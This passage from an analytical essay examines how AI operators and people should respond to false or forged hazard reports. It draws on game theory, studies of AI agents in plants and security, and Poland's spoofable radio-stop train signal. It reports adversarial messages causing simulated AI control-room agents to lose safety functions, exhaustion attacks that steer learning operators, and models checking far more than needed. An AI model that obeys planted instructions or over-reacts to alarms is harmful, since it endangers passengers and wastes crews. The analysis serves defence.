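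The results give total costs, not a rate of needless resets. Every test included an attacker, so the results can't show how often the agent would reset a healthy plant. In a real plant, where years may pass between attacks, an agent trained on constant attacks could reset machines far too often. Because its policy stays fixed after training, it would not become less responsive as false alarms accumulated, but it would also keep making the same needless resets until somebody retrained it.

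### Agents in warehouses and chemical plants

*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm-handling agent in live use at an Amazon warehouse dock. The agent follows a written procedure with 44 decision points and 19 possible actions. It first checks whether a measurement has crossed its alarm limit, then looks for the cause. It must also check constraints before taking the most expensive actions. For example, it may shut down a robot with a faulty suction cup only if the remaining robots can handle the flow of packages, or if the robot is making so many errors that running it is worse than stopping it.

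This procedure's fixed questions cover both sides of the threshold calculation. In an earlier version, the agent wrote new code to answer each question every time an alarm arrived. It now calls small programs that always give the same answer to the same data, so a hundred false alarms in a row would not change how they test the next alarm.

The programs reduced the overall error rate on 1,500 past alarms from 2.8% to 1.8% with one language model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. Kujanpää and colleagues count a needless shutdown and a missed fault each as one error and don't give a separate rate for needless shutdowns, so the figures don't show whether the agent is too ready to stop equipment or not ready enough.

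Chemical-plant agents have a different task: keeping the plant running safely through a fault. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated an acetone plant in 20 scenarios, each with one or more faults, such as a failed pump. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. With agents whose actions had to pass a check, it stopped in between 5 and 8 for three of the four language models tested.

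The kind of check mattered most for the fourth model, Llama 3.2 3B. It had 13 stops with no check, 7 when fixed rules screened its actions, and 15 when a language model judged them. The simulated plant has 11 protective functions that the agents cannot bypass, so a bad decision can cause an unnecessary stop but cannot disable the emergency shutdown.

Not all of the 18 stops were needless. In four scenarios where the plant lost cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single action that would have kept it running. Every scenario contained a real fault, so the study provides no false-alarm rate. The scenarios also did not test forged sensor readings, which might lead such an agent to switch off a healthy pump.

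False alarms are a large part of the case for using AI in industry. Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation*, write that analysts consider fewer than 20% of alarms from systems that monitor rotating machinery informative. They built agents that search old maintenance records to help analysts sort the alarms. Their preliminary evaluation relied on one experienced analyst, so it can't establish how many false alarms such agents would remove.

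Computer security provides better figures for both kinds of error. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model reviewed 114 scored alerts, of which 65 concerned real attacks and 49 were false. It closed about 90% of the false alerts, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it an attack, depending on the run. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks disappeared from the analysts' queue.

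Given these figures, a dismissal by this model is weak evidence that an alert is false. The model closed roughly 36% to 53% of the alerts that showed an attack, and about 90% of the false ones. A dismissal therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.4 to 0.6, which only halves the odds of an attack. In signal detection terms, the model's d′ is between about 1.2 and 1.8, and its criterion is cautious, meaning that it keeps an alert open only on strong evidence. That would suit a setting where false alarms do more harm than misses, but in security misses usually do more harm.

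### Can models adjust to costs and base rates?

An owner could change the criterion by telling the model how bad each kind of error is. Medical studies have tested whether this works. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) measures a language model's criterion separately from its sensitivity.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, re-examined a test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of clear medical emergencies and wrongly sent about 10% of other patients to hospital. The researchers asked several models for the probability of an emergency and, separately, for a decision. The models ranked the cases very well, so they differed mostly in how high a probability they required before acting.

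Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral. It then caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more needless referrals. Capable GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratios closely. Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios such as 100 to 1, and the ratio in the invented bridge example is 500 to 1.

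When no costs were stated, the models' default priorities varied widely, and the same model's priorities could change when it used more reasoning. An owner who replaced one model with another could therefore unintentionally change how readily trains stop. Instructions had much less effect on the smallest models without reasoning, which hardly responded to the stated costs.

Infrastructure owners may want to run small models on their own equipment. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on decisions where some errors were worse than others. When the models answered immediately, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Reasoning step by step reduced this to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models.

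The models also changed their probabilities when they were told what was at stake, though the evidence was the same. If an operator judges a bridge less likely to be damaged because halts are expensive, it counts that expense twice, once in the probability and again in the threshold for halting. Training reduced both faults and taught most of the models to notice when they hadn't been told one of the costs. Before training, they rarely noticed this when they answered immediately.

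Older open models did even worse. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) told four of them how serious each kind of error was, using three different wordings. The models responded correctly to increases in the seriousness of both kinds of error in only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording. They had often registered which error was worse, but did not reliably use this in their decisions.

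There is less evidence on how models use base rates. *Represented but misread* (2026) told models what share of a set of texts was written by AI, then asked about individual texts. Models that had not been trained as assistants adjusted by only 6% to 51% of the benchmark amount. Some assistant-trained models adjusted too much, and the wording of the sentence stating the share changed the result. This is a good reason to calculate the prior odds in ordinary software rather than tell the model in a prompt that bridges rarely collapse.

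Models can also make good decisions about checking. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven models in 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work or pay for protection. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios. The others did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

Most of the models checked too much. In 32 scenarios where a certain check was not worth its price, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for one 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. More than half of the unnecessary checks would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved the later decisions. After a partner failed, Gemini and Sonnet also bought more protection than the failure justified. This is the opposite of alarm fatigue, but on a railway it would use up inspection crews that might be needed to respond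 to a true report.

### What the developers' rules say

The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 describes how its general-access Claude models should behave and why. OpenAI reorganised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The table combines that version with more detailed rules from 2025, some of which OpenAI may have reworded since. The last column covers the operational technology guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, which is written for equipment owners, not models.

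| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec | CISA and ASD's ACSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified claims | Treat instructions in documents and tool outputs as information; be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority | Give no authority by default to instructions in quoted text or tool outputs | Check the AI system's output against other sensors and staff's own senses |
| Pausing | Avoid needless waiting, but consider asking a person just before a destructive action | Stay within the agreed scope and check before costly or irreversible steps | Build in failsafes so that a failure of the AI does not disrupt critical operations |
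| Drastic action | Keep to conventional, expected behaviour; prefer raising concerns or declining to acting alone | Limit side effects; do not become a self-appointed enforcer of law or morality | Keep language models out of safety decisions and limit active control without a person involved |
| Human override | Do not undermine legitimate oversight, including attempts to stop the model | Remain subject to human oversight and do not evade shutdown | Keep the ability to return to manual operation or conventional automation |

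Both developers' rules help against instructions hidden in a report. Under them, an email saying that a bridge has fallen has no authority to order the operator to stop every train in the region. Models do not always resist such pressure. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that adversarial messages led simulated control-room teams of AI agents to lose a critical safety function in 8.7% to 12.1% of sessions.

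The claim that the bridge has fallen is still evidence, and calling it "information" does not settle how much weight to give it. When Claude can't identify who sent a message, Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send it and choosing the response that would work best across that group. For a hazard report, this comes close to estimating a likelihood ratio, since the group includes honest witnesses, mistaken ones and forgers.

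The rules on pausing and drastic action are harder to apply, because a halt can be either a cautious pause or a drastic act. Stopping to ask a question is usually the cautious choice for a model that writes software, but a model that runs a power network can black out a hospital by stopping. The official guidance adds another difficulty, since a failsafe that avoids disruption may keep a process running when it should stop. A preference for conventional behaviour gives a clear answer only if the owner has already decided what is conventional. On a railway with a bridge-strike rule, for example, that preference would favour halting.

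Human override may mean that a supervisor wants to take control away from the AI operator, which both developers say the model should not resist. It may also mean that the supervisor orders the AI to restart trains over a bridge that nobody has inspected. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude object and decline to take part, as long as it does not obstruct legitimate oversight. An AI operator based on Claude could therefore refuse to restart the trains itself but leave staff free to do so manually. It would first need a reliable way to tell that the order came from a supervisor, because an attacker who wanted a collision could send the same message.

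The official guidance avoids much of this by giving language models less authority. If an owner follows it, the model can rank reports and propose a halt, while a person or conventional safety system decides. That protects the railway from a model's misjudgement, but the response to repeated false alarms then depends again on how people react to them.

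## What is the best rule when an adversary writes the reports?

Honest errors happen at about the same rate however the operator responds to reports. But forgers send fakes because they work, so the number of fakes depends on the operator's response.

In the worked example, an image of a damaged bridge had a likelihood ratio of 5,000 while fakes were rare, and the operator was right to halt. If forgers notice that such images cause halts, they make more of them, the ratio falls to 10 and the operator should carry on. Forging then achieves nothing, so the forgers stop, fakes become rare again and the operator should halt at the next image. The operator can't rely on a fixed estimate of the fake rate, because acting on the estimate changes how many fakes the forgers make.

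Computer security researchers have faced the same problem. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) describes an auditor who can check only some alerts, while people planning to break the access rules adapt to the auditor's policy. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) criticises an earlier model for assuming that both sides know the number of false alerts in advance, because that number is unpredictable in practice.

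### Messages that cost nothing to send

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its term for messages like an anonymous call about a bridge is *cheap talk*, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines as communication that is "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable".

Reports that cannot be verified can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a firm with a demanding job and an easy one, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If Sally would be happy only in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and the firm can believe her. If the demanding job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, the firm learns nothing from her claim that she is able.

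Between these cases, the sender wants to exaggerate a little. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the sender then reveals only a broad range containing the truth. Farrell and Rabin explain why a coarse message can be credible when a precise one is not. A track worker who thinks the railway is too relaxed about cracks might add a few millimetres to every measurement, and the railway would learn to subtract them. But the worker would hesitate to report a hairline crack as a collapse, because that would close the line. A report form with three grades of damage might therefore get more honest answers than one that asks for millimetres.

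Forged reports are harder to handle because a saboteur and an honest witness who report a fallen bridge both want the trains to stop. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves, for a model of cooperation between groups, that free messages carry no information when every type of sender wants the same response. The wording of a report can't distinguish the two, because the saboteur can copy whatever the witness would write. A report is still evidence of a hazard as long as few people want to cause a false halt, since everyone else stays silent when the bridge is sound.

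If words alone aren't believable, a sender can use a costly signal, which works when it is harder for a liar to send than for an honest person. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) examines a labour market where workers applied for jobs with short written proposals. Before language models, employers relied on the effort that went into a proposal as a sign of the worker's ability. Language models disrupted that signal by producing good proposals with almost no effort. Photographs of damage have also become a weaker signal, because AI can now fake them easily.

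### A small model of forgers and halts

Suppose a forger spends c on each fake and gains g from each halt it causes. The fakes look exactly like true reports, so the operator can choose only s, the probability that it halts on any given report. A fake earns the forger s × g on average, so forgers keep sending fakes while s × g is greater than c.

The table shows what happens at the invented bridge if the operator halts on every report and c is £10, with K still at £100,000 and L at £50 million.

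| Fakes per true report | Cost to forgers | Loss avoided | Wasted on needless halts | Net benefit of always halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | £200 | £50 million | £2 million | £48 million |
| 300 | £3,000 | £50 million | £30 million | £20 million |
| 500 | £5,000 | £50 million | £50 million | Nil |
| 1,000 | £10,000 | £50 million | £100 million | –£50 million |

Always halting is the best rule until fake reports outnumber true ones by 500 to 1. An owner who stopped halting after the first 20 false alarms would be making an expensive mistake.

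Now let g be £1,000 and suppose forgers can send as many fakes as they like. If the operator always halts, they send more than 500 and halting loses money. If it never halts, nobody pays for fakes, so the next report is probably true and the operator ought to halt. Neither rule is stable. The model has an *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own, when both sides are indifferent:

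- The operator halts with probability s = c/g, or 1%, so that a fake earns exactly what it costs.
- Forgers send 500 fakes per true report, so that halting and carrying on are equally good for the operator.

The 1% depends only on the forgers' costs and gains, so greater danger to passengers does not make the operator halt on a larger share of reports. If the trains carried twice as many people and L doubled, forgers would send 1,000 fakes per true report, and the operator would still halt on 1% of reports.

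The operator also does no better at this equilibrium than if it ignored every report, because halting for fakes loses as much as halting for true reports saves. An honest witness standing beside a real hole in the viaduct has a 1 in 100 chance of stopping the trains. If the cost of a fake, c, falls from £10 to 10p, that chance falls to 1 in 10,000, and as c approaches zero the channel becomes useless to honest witnesses. Some would stop calling, so fewer fakes would be needed to outnumber the true reports by 500 to 1.

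### What changes if the assumptions change

Real forgers have different motives. Suppose a halt is worth £20 to a prankster and £100,000 to an extortionist. Pranksters alone would lower the halting rate to 50%. Extortionists who could send 500 fakes per true report would lower it to 0.01%. If they could send only 100, pranksters would send the other 400 and the rate would stay at 50%. The equilibrium therefore depends on both how much the most determined forgers want a halt and how many fakes they can send.

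Forgers add fewer fakes when honest people also make mistakes, because both kinds of false report make halting less worthwhile. If 100 people mistake shadows for cracks for every one who sees real damage, forgers add only 400 fakes for each real report before halting stops being worthwhile. The operator still halts on 1% of reports.

If the forgers' budget limits them to 300 fakes per true report, they can't reach the threshold of 500, so the operator should halt every time. Halting costs £30 million for each real hazard, but ignoring the reports would cost £50 million. The advice changes at a budget of £5,000 per true report, which many saboteurs could afford. An owner who makes fakes more expensive or easier to reject raises that figure in proportion.

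The equilibrium also assumes that neither side can commit to a strategy in advance. Suppose instead that the operator publishes a rule and cannot depart from it. Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg* game, in which one side commits and the other responds. If the operator commits to halting on 0.9% of reports, a fake that costs £10 to make earns £9 on average, so forgers stop sending them. Every remaining report is honest, and the operator avoids an average of £450,000 in losses per true report, compared with nothing at the earlier equilibrium.

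That gain is small. If forgers can send only 300 fakes, always halting is worth £20 million per true report, more than 40 times as much. The gain also depends on a good estimate of g. If a halt is actually worth £2,000 to the forgers, each fake earns £18 and they send all they can. With 1,000 fakes per true report, the committed rule then loses an average of £450,000. Nobody can measure what a halt is worth to an anonymous saboteur, so the operator would have to set its halting rate well below its best estimate of c/g.

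### Exhaustion attacks

The forgers in this model want halts, so they give up when halts become rare. An exhaustion attacker instead wants the operator to stop believing reports, so a lower halting rate means the attack is succeeding.

Suppose an operator keeps a tally of anonymous calls, and halts for each new call as long as there has been more than one true call for every 500 false ones. So far it has had 2 true calls and 98 false ones. An attacker makes 902 more false calls, at a cost of £9,020. The operator halts for each of them, which wastes £90.2 million in total. The tally is then 2 true calls to 1,000 false ones, so the operator starts to ignore the calls. The attacker can now damage the bridge, or wait for a storm to damage it, and the operator will ignore a witness who calls to report it.

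A tally of only the latest 100 calls would fail sooner, after at most 100 false calls costing £1,000. Learning quickly helps when a sensor has just broken, but it makes this attack cheaper. The operator also may not recover unless somebody checks for a hazard after the calls it dismisses.

The tally goes wrong because it reflects who called in the past, whereas the truth of the next report depends on who is calling now and why. An operator could consider whether the false calls are preparation for a strike. If it puts the probability of that at 5% and expects any true report to be among the next 10, each of those has about a 1 in 200 chance of being true, which justifies a halt. But if the attacker hides the true report among the next 100, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000 and the operator should carry on. The extra 90 calls would cost the attacker £900.

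Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that an opponent can steer a wide class of learning programs, those that mostly choose whichever action has earned the most so far. In their example, the learner has three actions. For the first half of the game, the opponent plays a move that makes one of them do badly. It then switches to a move against which that action is the learner's best reply. The action takes almost all of the second half to make up for its bad record, so the learner avoids it, and the opponent averages about one point per round. With the best fixed strategy, even one announced in advance, the opponent would have averaged zero.

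Deng and colleagues prove that when a learner has only two actions, such as halting or carrying on, an opponent gains nothing extra by switching strategies if the learner is *no-regret*. A no-regret learner does about as well in the long run as the best single action would have done. This result does not protect a railway, because an attacker there has no need to switch. If the attacker keeps to a steady mix of just over 500 fakes for every strike, the operator's best response is to carry on, and every strike succeeds. At £10 a fake, that costs about £5,000 per strike.

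Adding slow running gives the operator a third action, so the two-action proof no longer applies. An adversary can steer the learner in some three-action games, but this does not show that it can steer a railway with a graded response. Deng and colleagues also show that a learner with a stronger guarantee, called *no-swap-regret*, is safe from this extra loss with any number of actions. For each action it has taken, such a learner checks whether a different one would have done better on those same occasions. The operator would have to review the calls it ignored separately, and somebody would have to find out whether they were true.

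Other work qualifies the threat. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) attributes it to the learner's memory, which can keep its responses far from the best one for many rounds. But *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) argues that the learner in the three-action example does not do badly by the usual measure, and that such learners are better described as predictable than exploitable. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proves that no efficient method finds the best way to exploit a learner in every game. An attacker doesn't need the best way, though, and can make 902 phone calls without any mathematics. These results also concern averages over many rounds, where one bad round hardly counts, but good rounds can't make up for a collapsed railway bridge.

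An attacker can also use up people's attention without changing what they believe. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) models an operator who receives a stream of alerts, some real and some feints. The operator judges an alert more accurately when given more time without interruption. Software can help by highlighting only some alerts, such as every second or third, and making the rest inconspicuous. The operator then inspects fewer alerts but makes fewer mistakes about them. In the paper's simulations, risk was lowest when the software made some alerts inconspicuous. *RADAMS* (2021), which studies the same kind of attack, distinguishes human weaknesses that brief training can fix, such as poor security awareness, from innate ones, such as limited attention.

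An AI operator is more likely to run short of inspection crews than of attention, but the trade-off is similar. Six crews may do worse by trying to visit 40 bridges at once than by properly inspecting the most doubtful ones. Huang and Zhu's model assumes a fixed proportion of feints, but a real attacker would adjust it. The software also highlights alerts on a regular cycle, so an attacker who worked out the cycle could time the real strike to fall between inspections.

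People can come to disbelieve warnings even without an attacker. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) models an authority that sees either a stronger or a weaker sign of danger and may order people to leave. If it sometimes gives the order on the weaker sign, people can have rational grounds to disobey some of the time. Staff who receive inspection orders from an AI operator are in much the same position, and they could respond slowly to a very cautious operator even if they understand its rule perfectly.

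### What published models prove about random rules

The operator in the small model halts at random. Randomizing is also the recommended strategy in several published models, but in most of them the attacker is trying to avoid an alarm. Someone who forges a hazard report is trying to set one off, so only part of the mathematics applies here.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio study a defender who sorts users into attackers and ordinary people. They prove that the defender has to choose at random among thresholds based on how much the attacker would gain. The attacker's best reply is to imitate ordinary users, but only in the ways that benefit the attacker most. These results depend on the attacker losing something when detected, but someone who posts a fake picture from a throwaway account loses almost nothing when a railway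 dismisses it.

*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) describes a *randomised threshold* as one that the defender draws from a probability distribution, with a fixed threshold as the special case in which one value is certain. Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021) use randomised thresholds in industrial control in *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*. Their attacker falsifies sensor readings while trying to stay below the level that triggers an alarm. The defender switches at random between low and high thresholds, so the attacker is unsure how much it can falsify the readings without triggering the alarm. The paper establishes exactly when an equilibrium with random switching exists and demonstrates the method on a simulated system of four water tanks.

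Randomised thresholds rely on a detected attacker gaining nothing. An intruder who wanted the plant to stop would push the readings above the highest threshold. Similarly, a forger who can match the most convincing true reports will pass any credibility threshold that those reports pass, whether or not the operator varies it. Randomising is therefore a good defence against someone hiding a real fault, but a poor one against someone inventing a fault.

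*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) contains the result that applies most closely to public hazard reports. Geary and Gouk assume that the rule is public and that people spend resources to change how they appear and get a favourable decision. A forger who wants a halt fits this description. The best randomised rule is never worse than the best fixed one, because a fixed rule is one of the options. It is strictly better if the best fixed rule still makes errors and there are two equally good rules that nobody can cheat at once. For instance, a railway might choose at random whether to compare a report with camera footage or with strain gauges, if a forger could tamper with either but not both. However, Geary and Gouk count every error equally, so a railway would have to repeat the calculation with misses counting 500 times as much.

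Sometimes no rule is good enough. Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018), in *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, consider an attacker who can cause both false alarms and misses by altering the evidence, up to some limit, whether or not there is anything to detect. They identify when the two situations become impossible to tell apart reliably, even with very long records, and find an attack that works best against every possible defence. Their limit on alteration is reasonable for tampering with a long stream of sensor data, but it hardly applies to a public report, which a forger can write from scratch. Detecting a forged report may therefore be harder than their conditions suggest.

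In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, Hammar and Stadler (2023) study a contest over when to cut off an intruder. The defender has a fixed number of increasingly disruptive measures. The last one blocks all outside access, which ends the intrusion but also cuts off legitimate clients, much as a halt does. They prove that the best strategies have a threshold form, so that a defender acts once an intrusion is probable enough. Their attacker sees everything the defender sees, but cannot influence the alerts that occur when there is no intrusion, which follow a fixed pattern. The model therefore excludes an attacker who triggers false alerts, as the forger of a hazard report does.

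An owner who assumes the worst about attackers may end up with a weaker defense. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024) describes tests of AI agents defending a simulated network of 50 computers against ransomware. One agent trained against attackers who could see everything it saw, and another against attackers with limited knowledge. The first performed worse on average. It used the most expensive measure, restoring a computer to its original state, for 42% of its actions, compared with 33% for the second. The paper concludes that overestimating the attacker leads to overreaction to false alarms.

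Part of the difference may come from training, because the pessimistic defender settled early on limiting its losses and stopped looking for ways to win. The false alerts were also random rather than forged. With forged reports, pessimism can push the operator in the opposite direction. An owner who expects unlimited fakes and commits to the 0.9% rule avoids an average loss of £450,000 per true report. If forgers could have sent only 20 fakes, halting every time would have been worth £48 million.

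### Is it defensible to halt at random?

Under the 0.9% rule, an operator carries on after 991 of every 1,000 true reports. If the rule deters forgers as intended, nearly all the reports the operator ignores are true. After a collapse, an inquiry would learn that the operator had received a warning, had good reason to believe it and had let the train run because of a random number.

The rule has some advantages. Compared with ignoring every report, halting on a few saves some lives and endangers nobody. Each honest report has the same chance of causing a halt, so a witness with an unfamiliar accent or a cheap phone isn't at a disadvantage. The owner can also publish the probability and record every draw, which makes the rule easier to audit than a model's judgement. The draw would have to come from separate software, because a language model can't reliably halt 0.9% of the time when asked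 to.

But a random rule like this is hard to keep. Once forgers have given up, the operator would do better to halt on every report, and any supervisor who understood this would want to override the rule. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) proves that in many natural cases with a single measured feature, the decision-maker would want to abandon any random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed rule. The paper suggests restricting the decision-maker's information to make the commitment hold, but a railway would struggle to justify to passengers why it deliberately kept its operator from learning about damaged bridges. The law may also forbid randomness, as it does for college admissions in some jurisdictions.

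Slowing the trains is usually better than a random halt. At the invented bridge, slowing them costs £5,000 and avoids half the loss, so it stays worthwhile until there are 5,000 fakes per true report. At £10 each, those fakes would cost forgers £50,000. Slowing a train is probably also worth much less to a forger than stopping one. If it is worth less than £10, nobody will pay for a fake to cause it, and the operator can slow the trains for every report.

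Randomness is also easier to justify when it decides which reports the crews inspect. Some bridges have to wait under any rule, and choosing randomly among equally credible reports prevents an attacker from predicting which ones the crews will inspect last.

Neither measure is enough for a viaduct that looks sound but would collapse under a train at any speed. If people could die there, the owner should halt trains on every report as long as forgers can't send more than about 500 fakes for each true report, and should budget for the needless halts.

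## What has happened where stop signals were cheap to fake?

In Poland, anyone with a cheap radio transmitter can stop a train. In 2024 the railway received about 15 false or unnecessary stop signals for each justified one, and trains still stopped for them. In the invented bridge example, halting every time would remain worthwhile until there were 500 such signals for each justified one. India's aviation authorities received about 1,000 hoax bomb threats in 2024 and became more selective about how they responded. Airline pilots may also be responding more selectively to cockpit alarms that go off when armies interfere with satellite navigation.

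### Poland's radio-stop signal

In August 1980, a freight train set off without permission near Otłoczyn and ran towards an oncoming passenger train. Signallers knew the trains would collide but could not stop either one, and 67 people died. Poland then decided to introduce *radio-stop*, an emergency signal that makes trains within range brake, according to *Radio-Stop nie wiadomo skąd* (2023), an article in the railway magazine Z Biegiem Szyn.

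Polish trains can't verify who sent a stop signal. *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains* (Schneier, 2023) quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who said the equipment to send one costs as little as $30. The sender can reuse the equipment, so each further signal costs almost nothing, though sending it still carries a risk of arrest.

Late on Friday 25 August 2023, somebody repeatedly sent a false stop signal around Szczecin, in north-west Poland, and played the Russian national anthem over the railway's radios. The signals delayed more than 20 services. On Sunday morning, more false signals stopped several trains in Podlaskie, on the other side of the country. Over the weekend, false signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023).

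Police arrested two men in Białystok that Sunday and accused them of sending three of the Podlaskie signals. One was a police officer, whom the force later dismissed. Notes from Poland (2023) reports that prosecutors charged both with spreading a sense of threat and endangering land traffic, offences that carry up to eight years in prison. False signals continued after the arrests, so other people must have been sending them too.

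Some officials blamed Russia at once, including Zbigniew Hoffmann, secretary of the government's security and defence committee, who said he had no doubt about it. Stanisław Żaryn, who spoke for the security services, said Russia had an interest in destabilising Poland, but that this did not show it had sent the signals and he had no information that did. The security news site Niebezpiecznik thought the signals were probably pranks. The anthem is weak evidence of Russian involvement, since a prankster could play it as easily as a Russian agent. Neither of the charges depends on a link with Russia.

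### How many false signals, and how much delay?

Unauthorised signals were a familiar problem long before that weekend. Poland's rail regulator, state audit office (NIK) and rail accident commission (PKBWK) have all counted them, NIK in *Funkcjonowanie systemów zarządzania kryzysowego na kolei* (2024) and PKBWK in *Raport Roczny za rok 2024* and earlier annual reports. Their figures don't always agree.

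| Year | Regulator | NIK | Train delay recorded by NIK (minutes) | PKBWK: sender unknown or outside the railway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 541 | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 709 | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 537 | 488 | 495 | – |
| 2021 | 557 | 440 | 1,785 | 460 |
| 2022 | 482 | 482 | 560 | – |
| 2023 | – | 561 (to 30 September) | 1,494 (to 30 September) | 676 |
| 2024 | – | – | – | 806 |

Better recording may explain part of the rise after 2022, and so may publicity. Niebezpiecznik predicted more cases because anyone could stop trains this way. According to the regulator's report for 2018, some senders were thieves who had stopped freight trains to steal from them.

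The delays were small. NIK's figures add up to 1,971 unauthorised signals and 4,334 minutes of delay over nearly four years, or just over two minutes per signal, whereas the false picture at Lancaster held up trains for an hour and a half. In March 2022, a faulty software update to Polish signalling equipment delayed trains by 128,579 minutes in about a day, roughly 30 times the total from the unauthorised signals.

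Quick checks explain much of this. In Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*, Ireneusz Merchel, then head of the track company PKP PLK, says the signaller and driver contact each other immediately after a stop signal to check whether it came from their area. If it didn't, trains move again within minutes. The railway reduced K, the harm done by a needless halt, without changing its threshold for stopping.

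PKP PLK also tried to find the senders, with less success. An earlier NIK audit, covering 2012 to mid-2017, found that the company did little more than record the signals and open investigations, and that its railway guards were rarely effective. By the time of the 2024 audit, the company was also checking the identification numbers of locomotives within range and asking train operators to explain unjustified signals. Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) reports in *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* that a 57-year-old man stopped trains on Wrocław's bridges for more than a year before officers caught him in the act.

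### Did Polish drivers stop believing the signal?

The accident commission, PKBWK, recorded 1,033 signals in 2024, of which outsiders sent 806. Railway staff sent the other 227. Of these, 63 were justified and 164 proved unnecessary, so almost three-quarters of staff alarms would have been needless even without forgers. The commission's figures point against a prediction made in 2023 by a reader of Schneier's blog, that widespread abuse would lead the railway to disable automatic braking and drivers to ignore the signal.

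In June 2025 the commission recommended a new use for the radio-stop signal after an accident at a level crossing west of Warsaw. Local rules would require signallers to send it if the crossing's automatic equipment failed while a train was approaching. Accident investigators would be unlikely to recommend this if they thought drivers no longer responded to the signal.

Justified signals fell from 70 in 2023 to 63 in 2024, while false ones increased. The drop of seven could easily be chance. Staff might also have used the system less because they had lost faith in it, but that is hard to reconcile with their sending more unnecessary alarms in 2024 than in 2023.

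The railway treats reports from the public differently. Polish level crossings carry a yellow sticker with an identification number, which callers to the 112 emergency line can read out to give the exact location. In 2024 the railway recorded 8,560 reports of possible danger through this line. It slowed trains in 764 cases and halted them in 402, or fewer than one in 20 reports. Here somebody had to decide which reports described a danger to trains, and many of those that led to neither measure may have concerned faults that did not endanger a train.

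If Polish railways are missing true warnings, they are more likely to be missing reports that depend on someone's judgement than radio-stop signals. The train drivers' union ZZM (2026) describes three cases of serious track damage between 26 December 2025 and 13 January 2026. It says that each time someone had already reported possible damage, but the railway did not impose an adequate speed limit or halt trains. In the third case, between Kołobrzeg and Trzebiatów, a driver decided for himself to stop short of a broken rail. The union is in a dispute with the railway's management, and it does not blame false alarms for these failures.

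### Replacing the radio

After August 2023, PKP PLK decided to speed up the replacement of analogue radios with digital ones. The total cost was about 200 million zloty, and train companies bore most of it, according to Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*. Progress was slow, and train companies still had 42% of their devices to replace when Merchel described the checks on false signals.

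The digital system, GSM-R, entered full service on its first lines, around Warsaw and Gdańsk, on 14 December 2025. More lines followed on 8 March 2026, including the main lines from Warsaw to the German and Belarusian borders. PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) puts the total length covered at about 1,500 km. PKP PLK acknowledges that unauthorised alarms were one of the old radio's main flaws and says GSM-R greatly reduces the risk. Testing on the Central Railway Line, a major route, was due to begin in August 2026, according to Developing Telecoms.

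Authenticating the sender guards against false alarms from outsiders but not unnecessary ones from staff. It also makes the railway depend on the GSM-R radio network, whose failure stopped Germany's trains in June 2026.

### Hoax bomb threats to Indian airlines

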